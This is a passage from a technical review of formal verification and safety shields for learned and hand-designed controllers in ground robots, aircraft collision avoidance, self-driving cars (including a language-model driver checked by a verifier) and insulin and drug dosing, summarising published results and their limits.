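Walls don't move, and obstacles that do move require a more careful definition of safety. No controller can prevent a collision with someone who runs into a parked robot. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore ask which collisions would be the robot's fault, and give several answers. As an illustration, suppose the robot from the earlier example meets a vehicle that approaches at up to 1.5 metres per second. The vehicle's driver needs half a second to react, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. If the robot reacts instantly, it has to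 begin braking at these distances:

| Property | What it requires | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never hits a stationary obstacle | 2 m |
| Passive safety | The robot is at rest in any collision with a moving obstacle | 5 m |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot also leaves the vehicle room to stop | 6.9 m |

The extra 3 metres for passive safety is how far the vehicle can travel during the 2 seconds the robot needs to stop. Passive friendly safety adds the vehicle's own reaction and braking distance, so the robot cannot stop directly in front of a vehicle and leave the driver no way to avoid it. A fourth property, passive orientation safety, covers robots with a limited field of view and makes them responsible only for what they can sense.

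Mitsch and colleagues proved all four in KeYmaera, the theorem prover used for the cart and the stop sign. The guarantees have no time limit and allow for reaction delays and bounded errors in the sensors and motors. They also hold for any values of the robot's speed and braking power, so the same proofs apply to other robots with the same kind of motion. Friendly safety needs a more complicated formula than the others because it requires that, for every run of the robot, at least one run of the obstacle avoids a collision. The team also proved that, under stated conditions, a safe robot can still reach its destination.

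These results are about a mathematical model of a robot. Mitsch and colleagues prove properties of its motion but don't verify the code. They mention earlier work that proved a C program correctly implements a standard obstacle-avoidance algorithm, but argued only informally that the resulting motion was safe. Platzer describes later work that connects proofs about motion to code through a chain of theorem provers and runtime checks like those in Fulton and Platzer's cruise control.

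### The collision-avoidance system ACAS X

The closest industrial comparison is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft must carry. Both systems advise the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Engineers based the rules of TCAS on the geometry of flight paths. For ACAS X, they modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. An optimiser then produced a table of scores for each possible advisory. The table is a policy, just as a trained network is, but it was computed from a known model rather than learned by trial and error.

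In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out a safe region for each advisory. A pilot who follows the advisory from any position and speed in that region will avoid a near-collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft. The researchers could not prove that ACAS X prevents every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. The table was also too large to verify directly.

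For the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the team traced the path of an aircraft that does the minimum required. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of g and then climbs steadily. Any aircraft that obeys the advisory stays on or above this path, so an intruder that stays far enough below it is safe. The team described each safe region with two equivalent formulas, one covering every future moment, which is easier to use in a proof, and one needing only simple arithmetic, which is easier to compare with the table. They proved in KeYmaera that the formulas are equivalent and that advisories issued inside the safe regions never lead to a near-collision.

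The proof assumes that both aircraft fly in straight lines when viewed from above, that the intruder never changes its vertical speed, and that the system knows both positions exactly. It allows for the pilot taking a few seconds to respond.

The team compared the safe regions with the table at all 648.6 billion combinations of values that the table covers. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 2.3 per cent were counterexamples, where ACAS X gave an advisory outside that advisory's safe region although a provably safe one existed. The other 97.7 per cent is not a success rate, because it includes situations in which no advisory was provably safe.

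In one counterexample, two aircraft fly head-on, 4,000 feet apart, and will meet in about 22 seconds. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descends at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. Without advice, they would cross in altitude well before they met and pass about 1,000 feet apart. ACAS X issues "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining about 150 feet, the intruder descends 1,100 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart. A major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers set out to improve that estimate.

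Many counterexamples were less serious because the first proof assumed that the pilot would follow the initial advisory for ever, whereas ACAS X often delays a disruptive advisory and issues a stronger one later if needed. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore proved new regions that allow for a later correction. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. They also report that the ACAS X developers had independently found one such "do not climb" case through simulation.

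The 2016 paper describes the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification. The team checked only the points in ACAS X's table, but in flight the system interpolates between them. The proof covers the safe regions for the model, not the table that gives the advice. Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers whether ACAS X could check each advisory against the regions in flight and replace any that failed, which would make the regions a shield. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption of a passive intruder and treats the encounter as a game between two pilots whose manoeuvres may interfere.

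### Where the proofs run out

Nearly all of these properties are limits on position, angle or speed. For example, the pole must not lean too far, the robot must not reach the wall, and two aircraft must stay at least a set distance apart. Such limits are easy to write as inequalities, and standard equations of motion predict whether a system will stay within them.

The proofs model people very simply. Mitsch and colleagues treat a pedestrian as an obstacle with a maximum speed, and the ACAS X proofs reduce the pilot to a delay and an acceleration. These models are enough to rule out some collisions, but they can't represent whether a robot startles someone, blocks a doorway during an evacuation, or hands over a knife by the blade.

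Tasks that involve physical contact are even harder to verify, because a rule against collisions no longer defines safety when the robot has to touch things. A robot that picks up an unfamiliar object doesn't know its weight, stiffness or friction, so a verifier has no reliable equations to work with. Surgery has both problems. Reinforcement learning is appealing there partly because engineers don't have to model how soft tissue deforms, but proving that a robot won't tear the tissue would require such a model.

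*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of learned controllers for surgical robots. Fewer than 3 per cent of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or an evaluation designed to meet regulations. Only seven studies compared the same task in simulation and on a physical robot, and success rates were up to 50 percentage points lower on the robot. The review found no report of a reinforcement learning policy operating autonomously in a living patient.

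## What has been proved for self-driving cars?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that no car on the road can be guaranteed never to be in a collision. For example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, may have no way to escape if one of them swerves into it. They propose guaranteeing instead that the car never causes a collision. Mitsch and colleagues similarly asked which collisions would be a robot's fault.

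Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematical terms. It starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

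### The safe following distance

For the first rule, the car behind assumes the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone could expect. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time, and then it brakes less hard than the car in front. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply, and b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

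Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking limits of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. It depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
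| Response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must start braking at b_min or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front. Every dangerous period begins at the safe distance, which by definition leaves enough room to stop, and ends with either a safe gap or the rear car at rest.

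A car can separately work out the limit that each of its neighbours imposes, then obey the strictest. This only works because the rules never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than b_max or the rear car brakes less hard than assumed, as the cart did on the wet floor. The rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. Assuming that other cars can stop instantly would be safer, but the rear car would then have to treat all traffic ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal driving impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the braking values, since these values define what one driver may assume about another.

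*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars that travel in the same direction and for cars that meet head-on in one lane. The head-on proof depends on both cars braking.

### Checking each plan during the drive

Keeping a safe following distance is not enough at a junction or when another car cuts in. Another approach computes everywhere that other road users could go and checks the car's plan against all of those possible movements. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated this in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the goal "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

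The region that other road users might occupy grows quickly with time. If a car ahead is moving at 10 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, after one second it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres further on. After two seconds, ignoring speed limits, it will be between 10 and 30 metres further on. A plan that covers several seconds will often cross this region, even though a collision is very unlikely. If a verifier rejected every such plan, the car could not drive in traffic.

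Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this by requiring only the beginning of a plan to be safe, as long as there is a way out afterwards. In each planning cycle, their software does the following:

1. It takes the plan that the car's ordinary planner proposes.
2. It computes all the positions that other road users could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
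3. It finds the last moment in the plan at which the car could still brake or swerve to safety.
4. From that moment, it computes a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids all those positions and ends in a state that can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a permitted place.

If all this succeeds, the car may start the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the last verified plan, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at its end. As with the backup controllers for robots, the car always has a verified manoeuvre to fall back on, whether the proposed plan comes from a neural network or anything else. The prediction and the fail-safe manoeuvre together took about 36 milliseconds to compute.

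Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. For one experiment, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner drove the BMW towards a foam car without reacting, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. In another, a vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. That vehicle existed only in the software, and the pedestrian in a third experiment was a foam figure with simulated movement. The experiments show that a real car can carry out the manoeuvres in time, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would detect real hazards.

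To measure how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and checked the driver's decisions afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) would have triggered the fail-safe manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff judged about half of these interventions to be justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. Most of the unjustified ones occurred because the software lacked information about who had right of way. Others occurred when the numerical solver failed or a car turned into a parking area that was not on the map. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

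These figures are encouraging, but they are for a human driver. Pek and Althoff did not test a learned planner, which might come close to the limit much more often.

The guarantee also does not cover every collision. The fail-safe manoeuvre ignores cars behind in the same lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. If the car stops suddenly and a tailgater hits it, the crash does not violate the guarantee. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules, but their own proof assumes that others obey traffic law. Their method can adjust its predictions when it detects that someone is breaking a rule, but this helps only if there is still time to react.

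### Shields in driving simulators

The shields described earlier are computed in advance, so they need a model small enough to search completely, which severely limits their use in driving. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) reports that the time to compute a shield grows exponentially with the length of the drive it covers. Researchers have therefore built shields for single situations.

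In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields that allow for delayed sensor data at a junction and a pedestrian crossing in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. If a pedestrian can move 1 metre in each half-second step and the data are three steps old, the pedestrian may be 3 metres closer than they appear. The car has moved too, because three of its commands have taken effect since the observation. A delay-resilient shield records those commands, works out every state the system could now be in, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

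The driver was CARLA's standard driving program, modified to drive recklessly, rather than a learned policy. In the junction scenarios, the shields prevented every collision, however the other car accelerated or braked. Longer delays made the car brake earlier, and the shield often switched on and off several times during one approach because the worst case it was designed for did not happen. Computing the junction shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three steps.

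At the crossing, the car occasionally reached a state in which the shield had no safe action available. This is impossible in the model, but it happened in simulation because the model rounds distances and speeds to a coarse grid, while the simulated car moves continuously. No violation followed, but the guarantee did not cover those moments. The safety property was also lenient. It counted a state as unsafe only if the car was moving faster than 2 metres per second near a pedestrian, so a car could hit someone at a lower speed without violating it.

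Cano Córdoba (2025), in his thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, measured how delay affected a shielded robot's score in a simpler grid world, where the robot collected treasure while avoiding a child who chased it. With one type of shield, the score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a delay of three steps. He concludes that such caution may make absolute shields impractical for driving, and tests a probabilistic shield instead.

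In this test, a controller trained by reinforcement learning steered a car through a simulated car park with pedestrians. The shield allowed an action if its probability of avoiding a collision was at least a fixed fraction of the best probability available. For example, if the fraction is 0.95, an action needs a probability of about 0.94 when the safest action has 0.99, but only 0.57 when the safest action has 0.6. The rule always allows at least one action, but it doesn't limit how high the risk of a collision can be.

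Cano Córdoba compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds:

| Average over the runs | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Acceleration or braking | 0.49 m/s² | 0.44 m/s² | 0.36 m/s² |
| Jerk (how abruptly this changes) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
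| Distance to the parking space | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |

The shield gave a smoother ride than the emergency brake without slowing the car. Using both made the car more cautious than using either alone. But the results varied so much between runs that 20 arrangements are weak evidence for differences of this size. The thesis gives no collision counts, so the comparison covers comfort and progress, not safety.

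In the shield's crude model, pedestrians chose a new random velocity at every step, so they could reverse direction instantly. Each pedestrian also had a separate shield, and the car could take only actions that all the shields allowed. If avoiding one person required braking and avoiding another required accelerating, the car would have no allowed action. This never happened in the tests, probably because braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds, though it might not be on a motorway.

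Simulator results for one driving policy may also be weak evidence about another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can accurately predict one policy's accident rate and still miss a strange manoeuvre by a new policy that would confuse human drivers.

### Traffic rules as formulas

To prove that a car drives legally, an engineer has to translate the law into logic. German traffic regulations require a driver to leave enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. "Enough" has to become a number, and the usual choice is a formula much like the RSS distance. The rule can then be written in temporal logic, a language for statements about how things change over time:

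always (if another vehicle is ahead, the gap exceeds the safe distance)

"Always" means at every time step. A second operator, "eventually", expresses goals. For example, "eventually always in the left lane" describes a completed lane change.

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses such formulas to check a language model's decisions. At each decision, the software describes the traffic in words and prompts the model for three ranked manoeuvres, such as "accelerate and change to the right lane". It translates each one into a formula, adds the traffic rules, and computes which states the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the other vehicles. If no such state remains at some point within the next few seconds, the manoeuvre is impossible or unsafe, and the software tries the next one. If all three fail, the car makes a fail-safe stop.

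In one example, the user had asked the car to drive faster as it approached a junction. The first suggestion from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, was to accelerate into the right lane. The collision check showed that the car would run out of collision-free positions after 2.4 seconds. The second suggestion, changing lane at a steady speed, failed too. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed the collision check but not the legal one. The car was already going so fast that it could restore the legal distance only by braking hard, and another rule forbids hard braking without a reason. The software therefore triggered a fail-safe stop, which Lin and colleagues define as a valid reason to brake hard.

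The check has a logical weakness because Lin and colleagues over-approximate the set of states that their own car can reach. Over-approximation is cautious for other vehicles, but it can be too optimistic for the car itself, because the states that remain may be ones that the real car could never reach. The firm guarantee therefore comes from the fail-safe stop, a specific manoeuvre that the software has already verified.

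The team compared the system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without formal checks, on a simulated motorway. The table shows the results for dense traffic on four lanes, with 30 runs of 30 time steps for each method. "Likely" means the check covered only the most probable movement of other vehicles, and "all" means it covered every movement they could make.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Distance in successful runs | Steps in fail-safe mode | Steps both safe and legal |
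|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | – | 8.0 of 30 |
| Likely movements | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% | 10.9 |
| Likely movements and traffic rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| All movements | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% | 14.1 |
| All movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% | 20.9 |

Checking against all movements prevented every collision, in this setting and the two others tested, and shortened the distance travelled by only about 7 per cent compared with DiLu. Adding the traffic rules shortened it far more, partly because most runs began with the cars illegally close together, so the car had to brake first. Even with the rules added, the car obeyed all of them in only about two-thirds of the time steps. Checking against likely movements alone was unreliable. In lighter traffic, it completed 83.3 per cent of runs without a collision, compared with 93.3 per cent for DiLu.

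The language model's contribution is less clear. GPT-4o took an average of 5.56 seconds to answer, which is far too slow for traffic, while verification took 0.03 seconds. A smaller model on a local computer needed 0.67 seconds. There were only 12 combinations of manoeuvres, and the verifier could check them all in less time than the language model needed to respond. The model is therefore mainly useful for choosing sensibly among safe options, for example by following a passenger's request.

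### What the car cannot see

All these proofs start from a list of the surrounding road users and their positions. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects everything as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a safe-distance rule in CARLA and read the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator. A real car has to infer these positions from cameras, radar or lidar, and a distance formula doesn't help if the car fails to detect a motorcycle.

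Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using redundant sensing systems to limit fatal errors to at most one per billion hours. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 30 billion miles of driving. But if two separate systems each miss a hazard once in about 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The researchers estimate that roughly 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate such a design. However, heavy rain or an unusual object could make both systems fail at once, so their failures may not be independent.

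Hidden road users are easier to include in a proof. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) describes a test in CARLA in which pedestrians step out from behind a parked truck at random times. A proof can cover such cases by assuming that someone is always about to appear. Suppose a pedestrian could step out 8 metres ahead, and the car responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. To stop in time, it has to pass the truck at no more than about 6 metres per second, or 22 km/h. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the online checks to such cases. The assumption makes the car slower, and on a street lined with parked vans it would have to drive slowly the whole way.

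Carmakers have taken part in some of this research. Pek and Althoff recorded their traffic data between two BMW sites, and the Technical University of Munich's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* is a project with Ford to verify a car's planned movements while it drives. This does not show that any car on sale uses a verified safety layer. If one did, its guarantee would still depend on the response times and braking limits the manufacturer chose.

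## What has been shown for insulin and other drug dosing?

A controller that doses insulin has no fallback comparable to that of a verified car, which brakes when it has no safe plan left and can usually stay where it stops. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin of their own, so their glucose climbs if the pump stops. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Glycemic Safety Tube* that persistently high glucose damages blood vessels, kidneys and nerves, while too much insulin can lead to coma or death. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), so the specification needs both an upper and a lower limit.

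Insulin given under the skin also takes time to reach the blood and more time to work, and it cannot be removed. If a controller gives a second dose because the first seems to have failed, the combined doses may push glucose too low an hour later. A rule that uses only the current glucose reading can therefore react too late.

The environment model is uncertain too. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, each patient's response changes over the day, and no sensor measures it directly.

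### A proof about a three-variable patient

Singh and colleagues proved a guarantee with no time limit using the Bergman minimal model, a standard description of glucose and insulin:

dG/dt = −S_G G − X(G + G_b) + D

dX/dt = −P₂X + P₃I

dI/dt = −n(I + I_b) + u/V

G is the patient's glucose minus its resting level G_b, I is the insulin in the blood minus its resting level I_b, and X is the effect of insulin on the tissues. D is the glucose arriving from a meal, and u is the rate at which the pump delivers insulin. The other letters are constants that differ between patients. The delay arises because the pump changes I, I gradually changes X, and only X lowers glucose.

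The controller follows the same chain in reverse, calculating the target insulin action from the glucose level, then the blood insulin needed to produce that action, and then the pump rate. For a patient with a resting glucose level of 80 mg/dL, the target is zero below 125 mg/dL and reaches its maximum at 180.

The proof shows that glucose always falls when it reaches 180 mg/dL and rises when it reaches 70, so it never crosses either limit. This holds for every patient whose constants lie within stated ranges and every meal below a stated strength, but only if the controller's settings meet several conditions. At 180, insulin action must outweigh the largest meal. At 70, the body's tendency to return to its resting glucose level must outweigh any remaining insulin action. The paper's average value for the strength of this tendency, S_G, is 0.028 per minute, which raises glucose by only 0.28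 mg/dL per minute at 70. Insulin action takes about 28 minutes to fade by half, so the condition at 70 limits how strong a meal the theorem can cover.

The team ran 300 three-day simulations on the same model, varying the patients' constants, the meals, or both, and glucose stayed within the limits throughout. They then tested the controller on a 13-variable simulator commonly used for insulin systems. With three meals a day, the six virtual patients spent between 1.25 and 10.42 per cent of the time above 180, and none went below 70. This is a good clinical result, since the international target is at least 70 per cent of readings in range. But the theorem rules out any time above 180, so the guarantee did not hold in the more realistic model.

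The controller is also a fixed formula that engineers designed by hand, not a learned policy.

Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, used a more detailed model and sought a weaker guarantee. Their patient model includes nine variables, three meals of random size and timing, and a noisy sensor that takes a reading every five minutes. They searched for PID controller settings that would, with at least 95 per cent probability, keep glucose between 4 and 16 mmol/L (about 72 to 288 mg/dL) for 24 hours and close to its target in the last half hour. They set a high upper limit because a brief rise in glucose after a meal does less harm than low glucose.

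The search used quick, approximate simulations, and then a slower solver that accounts for its own numerical errors checked the best candidates. For the best controller, the 99 per cent confidence interval for the probability of staying safe ran from 94.2 to 99.2 per cent. The controller may well be safe enough, but the method could not certify it because the lower end of the interval is below 95 per cent.

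Other work has proved or tested narrower properties. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) computes the largest single meal that never takes the modelled patient into an unsafe state. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) checks only an upper glucose limit for a simulated adolescent who eats two to five meals a day, so a controller that gave a massive overdose of insulin could still pass.

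### Learned policies on new patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether a policy that is safe for one patient is also safe for others. They used eight algorithms that try to limit a safety cost during training, including CPO, whose average cost did not reveal some very bad episodes in the navigation task described earlier.

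The simulated patients had type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 diabetes with a pump, or type 2 diabetes without one. People with type 2 diabetes still produce some insulin but respond to it poorly. Each type included children, adolescents and adults, so there were nine patient groups and 72 combinations of algorithm and group. For each combination, the team trained a policy on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others for seven days. Every five minutes, the policy could recommend insulin, carbohydrate, or both. Pump users also received a fixed background supply of insulin.

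Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83 to 89 per cent of the time in the patients used for training, but only 74 to 78 per cent of the time in new patients. The eighth, PCPO, reached only 37 per cent even in its training patients, so it had never learned the task.

Kwon and colleagues also report a risk index that gives more weight to readings further out of range. A reading of 50 mg/dL is only 20 below the lower limit, but it counts about as much as a reading of 250, which is 70 above the upper limit. Each of the seven working algorithms had an average index below 5 on its training patients and above 5 on new patients.

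The team then added two kinds of shield to the trained policies. The rule-based shield imitates safety features of commercial insulin pumps. If glucose is below 70, it forces the patient to eat and blocks insulin doses. If glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks insulin doses. If glucose is above 250 and little insulin from earlier doses is still active, it forces a correction dose.

The predictive shield uses a neural network to forecast glucose over the next two hours. The network adapts to each patient by combining learned patterns in proportions that fit the patient's recent data. The shield takes the policy's highest-rated insulin doses, pairs each with every possible amount of carbohydrate, and penalises any combination that the network predicts will take glucose too low or too high.

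The table shows the results on new type 1 patients for two of the algorithms:

| Algorithm and shield | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Time in range | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 12.43% | 0.34% | 81.73% | 4.82 |
| CPO, rule-based | 1.83% | 7.11% | 82.73% | 6.00 |
| CPO, predictive | 5.52% | 0.17% | 86.92% | 3.23 |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 13.33% | 1.99% | 78.72% | 5.49 |
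| PPO-Lag, rule-based | 3.47% | 14.17% | 73.15% | 9.35 |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 4.04% | 2.39% | 85.81% | 3.90 |

For all eight algorithms, the rule-based shield was the better of the two at preventing lows, but it also increased highs and worsened the risk index. Kwon and colleagues trace this to a cycle in which a forced correction dose drives glucose too low, the shield forces the patient to eat, and glucose shoots up again. Each rule is sensible by itself, but none accounts for the last intervention's effect over the next hour.

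The predictive shield reduced glucose lows for all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes. It slightly increased highs for four, including PPO-Lag, but improved the risk index for all eight. The largest gains were in type 2 patients with pumps, whose time in range rose from 82.33 to 95.22 per cent with CPO. Time in range also improved in type 2 patients without pumps, but their glucose fluctuated more with several algorithms.

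The shield can only select from actions the policy proposes, so it cannot compensate for a bad policy. With PCPO, time in range for type 1 patients stayed at about 35 per cent.

### Why the predictive shield is not a guarantee

Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about their shield. Suppose that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the next two hours. If the shield allows only actions whose predicted minimum glucose is at least 70 + ε, then glucose stays at or above 70 for those two hours with a probability of at least 1 − α. They also prove a matching result for the upper limit.

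The mathematics is simple and correct, but the assumption about the forecast is doubtful. The shield uses a limit of 80 mg/dL, which makes the margin ε 10 mg/dL. The team chose this margin to be about twice the network's typical error, which was 4.4 mg/dL in one evaluation. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error was about 13 mg/dL for adults with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. Some of these errors are underestimates, which do not threaten the lower limit. Even so, the average error for children is three times the margin, so their forecasts will probably miss by more than the margin quite often, and the theorem then guarantees very little.

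The shield also differs from the one in the theorem because it makes flagged actions less likely without forbidding them. It subtracts a fixed penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the action's score before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a 60 per cent probability and a safe one 40 per cent. A penalty of 5 reduces the dangerous dose's probability to about 1 per cent. And since the shield forecasts the effects of only the doses that the policy scores highest, penalising all of them can make a dose it hasn't checked more likely.

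The predictive check also pauses when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, leaving the decision to the policy, because small amounts of noise in this range made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend carbohydrate. With or without a shield, the simulator rejects insulin doses when glucose is below 70, but between 70 and 80 a dose can go ahead without a forecast. This may be a reasonable engineering choice, but it suspends the check where a guarantee against low glucose matters most.

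Real patients would add further problems. The policies in the study are given the time and size of the next scheduled meal, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong. Singh and colleagues' controller doesn't need this meal information. Formal shields with known models don't rely on a learned forecast, but nobody has an exact model of an individual patient.

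### Sepsis, anaesthesia and infusion pumps

For most other drugs, the environment model is even less certain. Sepsis is an infection that causes organs to fail, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system, learned from hospital records to recommend doses of both. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) note that experts have no consensus on safe treatment and that there is no good simulator for exploring its limits. They therefore built a safety case, a structured argument based on specific hazards, instead of attempting a formal proof.

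They defined four hazardous decisions:

- giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) are both low
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who has already accumulated a lot of it and whose blood pressure is normal

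Clinicians made one of these hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decision points. The original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079. The team then retrained the system with a reward that deducted 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the count to 18,929. That is 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians made, but still 1.9 per cent of all decision points.

A simple filter could bring this number to zero, since each hazard is a combination of a few measurements and a dose. It is less clear whether a total ban would be right. Festor and colleagues note that low and high blood pressure have no clear thresholds, and that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need a high one. When blood pressure was very low, clinicians had withheld treatment in more than half of the recorded cases, perhaps because some of those patients were otherwise fairly well.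 It would be easy to prove that the AI Clinician never makes these four decisions, but the value of the proof would depend on thresholds that doctors dispute.

The counts also come entirely from old records. They show what the system would have recommended in states that clinicians' treatment had produced, but not what would have happened to patients if clinicians had followed its advice. Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself".

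A hard dose limit gives a firmer assurance, but only that the dose stays within the limit. In *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on hospital records to recommend doses of two anaesthetics. The policy can change the propofol rate by at most 15 micrograms per kilogram per minute at a time and set ketamine between 0 and 20, and it defers to the clinician when it is too uncertain. The team reports no violations of its safety constraints, compared with 4.2 per cent for a version without them. These results were measured on past cases, and keeping to a dose limit doesn't show that a frail patient's blood pressure will tolerate the dose. The predicted improvements in blood pressure are also estimates from the records.

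Some formal work on anaesthesia uses controllers that are not learned. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) uses falsification, a systematic search for runs that break the specification, to make a safety-preserving controller less cautious.

The physics is much better understood when the controller only manages the flow of drugs through tubing. In intensive care, several drugs often share one catheter. A change at the pump can take more than half an hour to have its full effect at the catheter's tip, especially at the low flow rates used for children. In *Transport physics-informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps*, Chandran Suja, Detry and colleagues (2025) modelled how the drugs move and mix on the way. Their software coordinates the pumps using either direct optimisation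 or a learned policy. The optimisation has hard limits on flow rates, swings in concentration, and how far delivery may overshoot its target.

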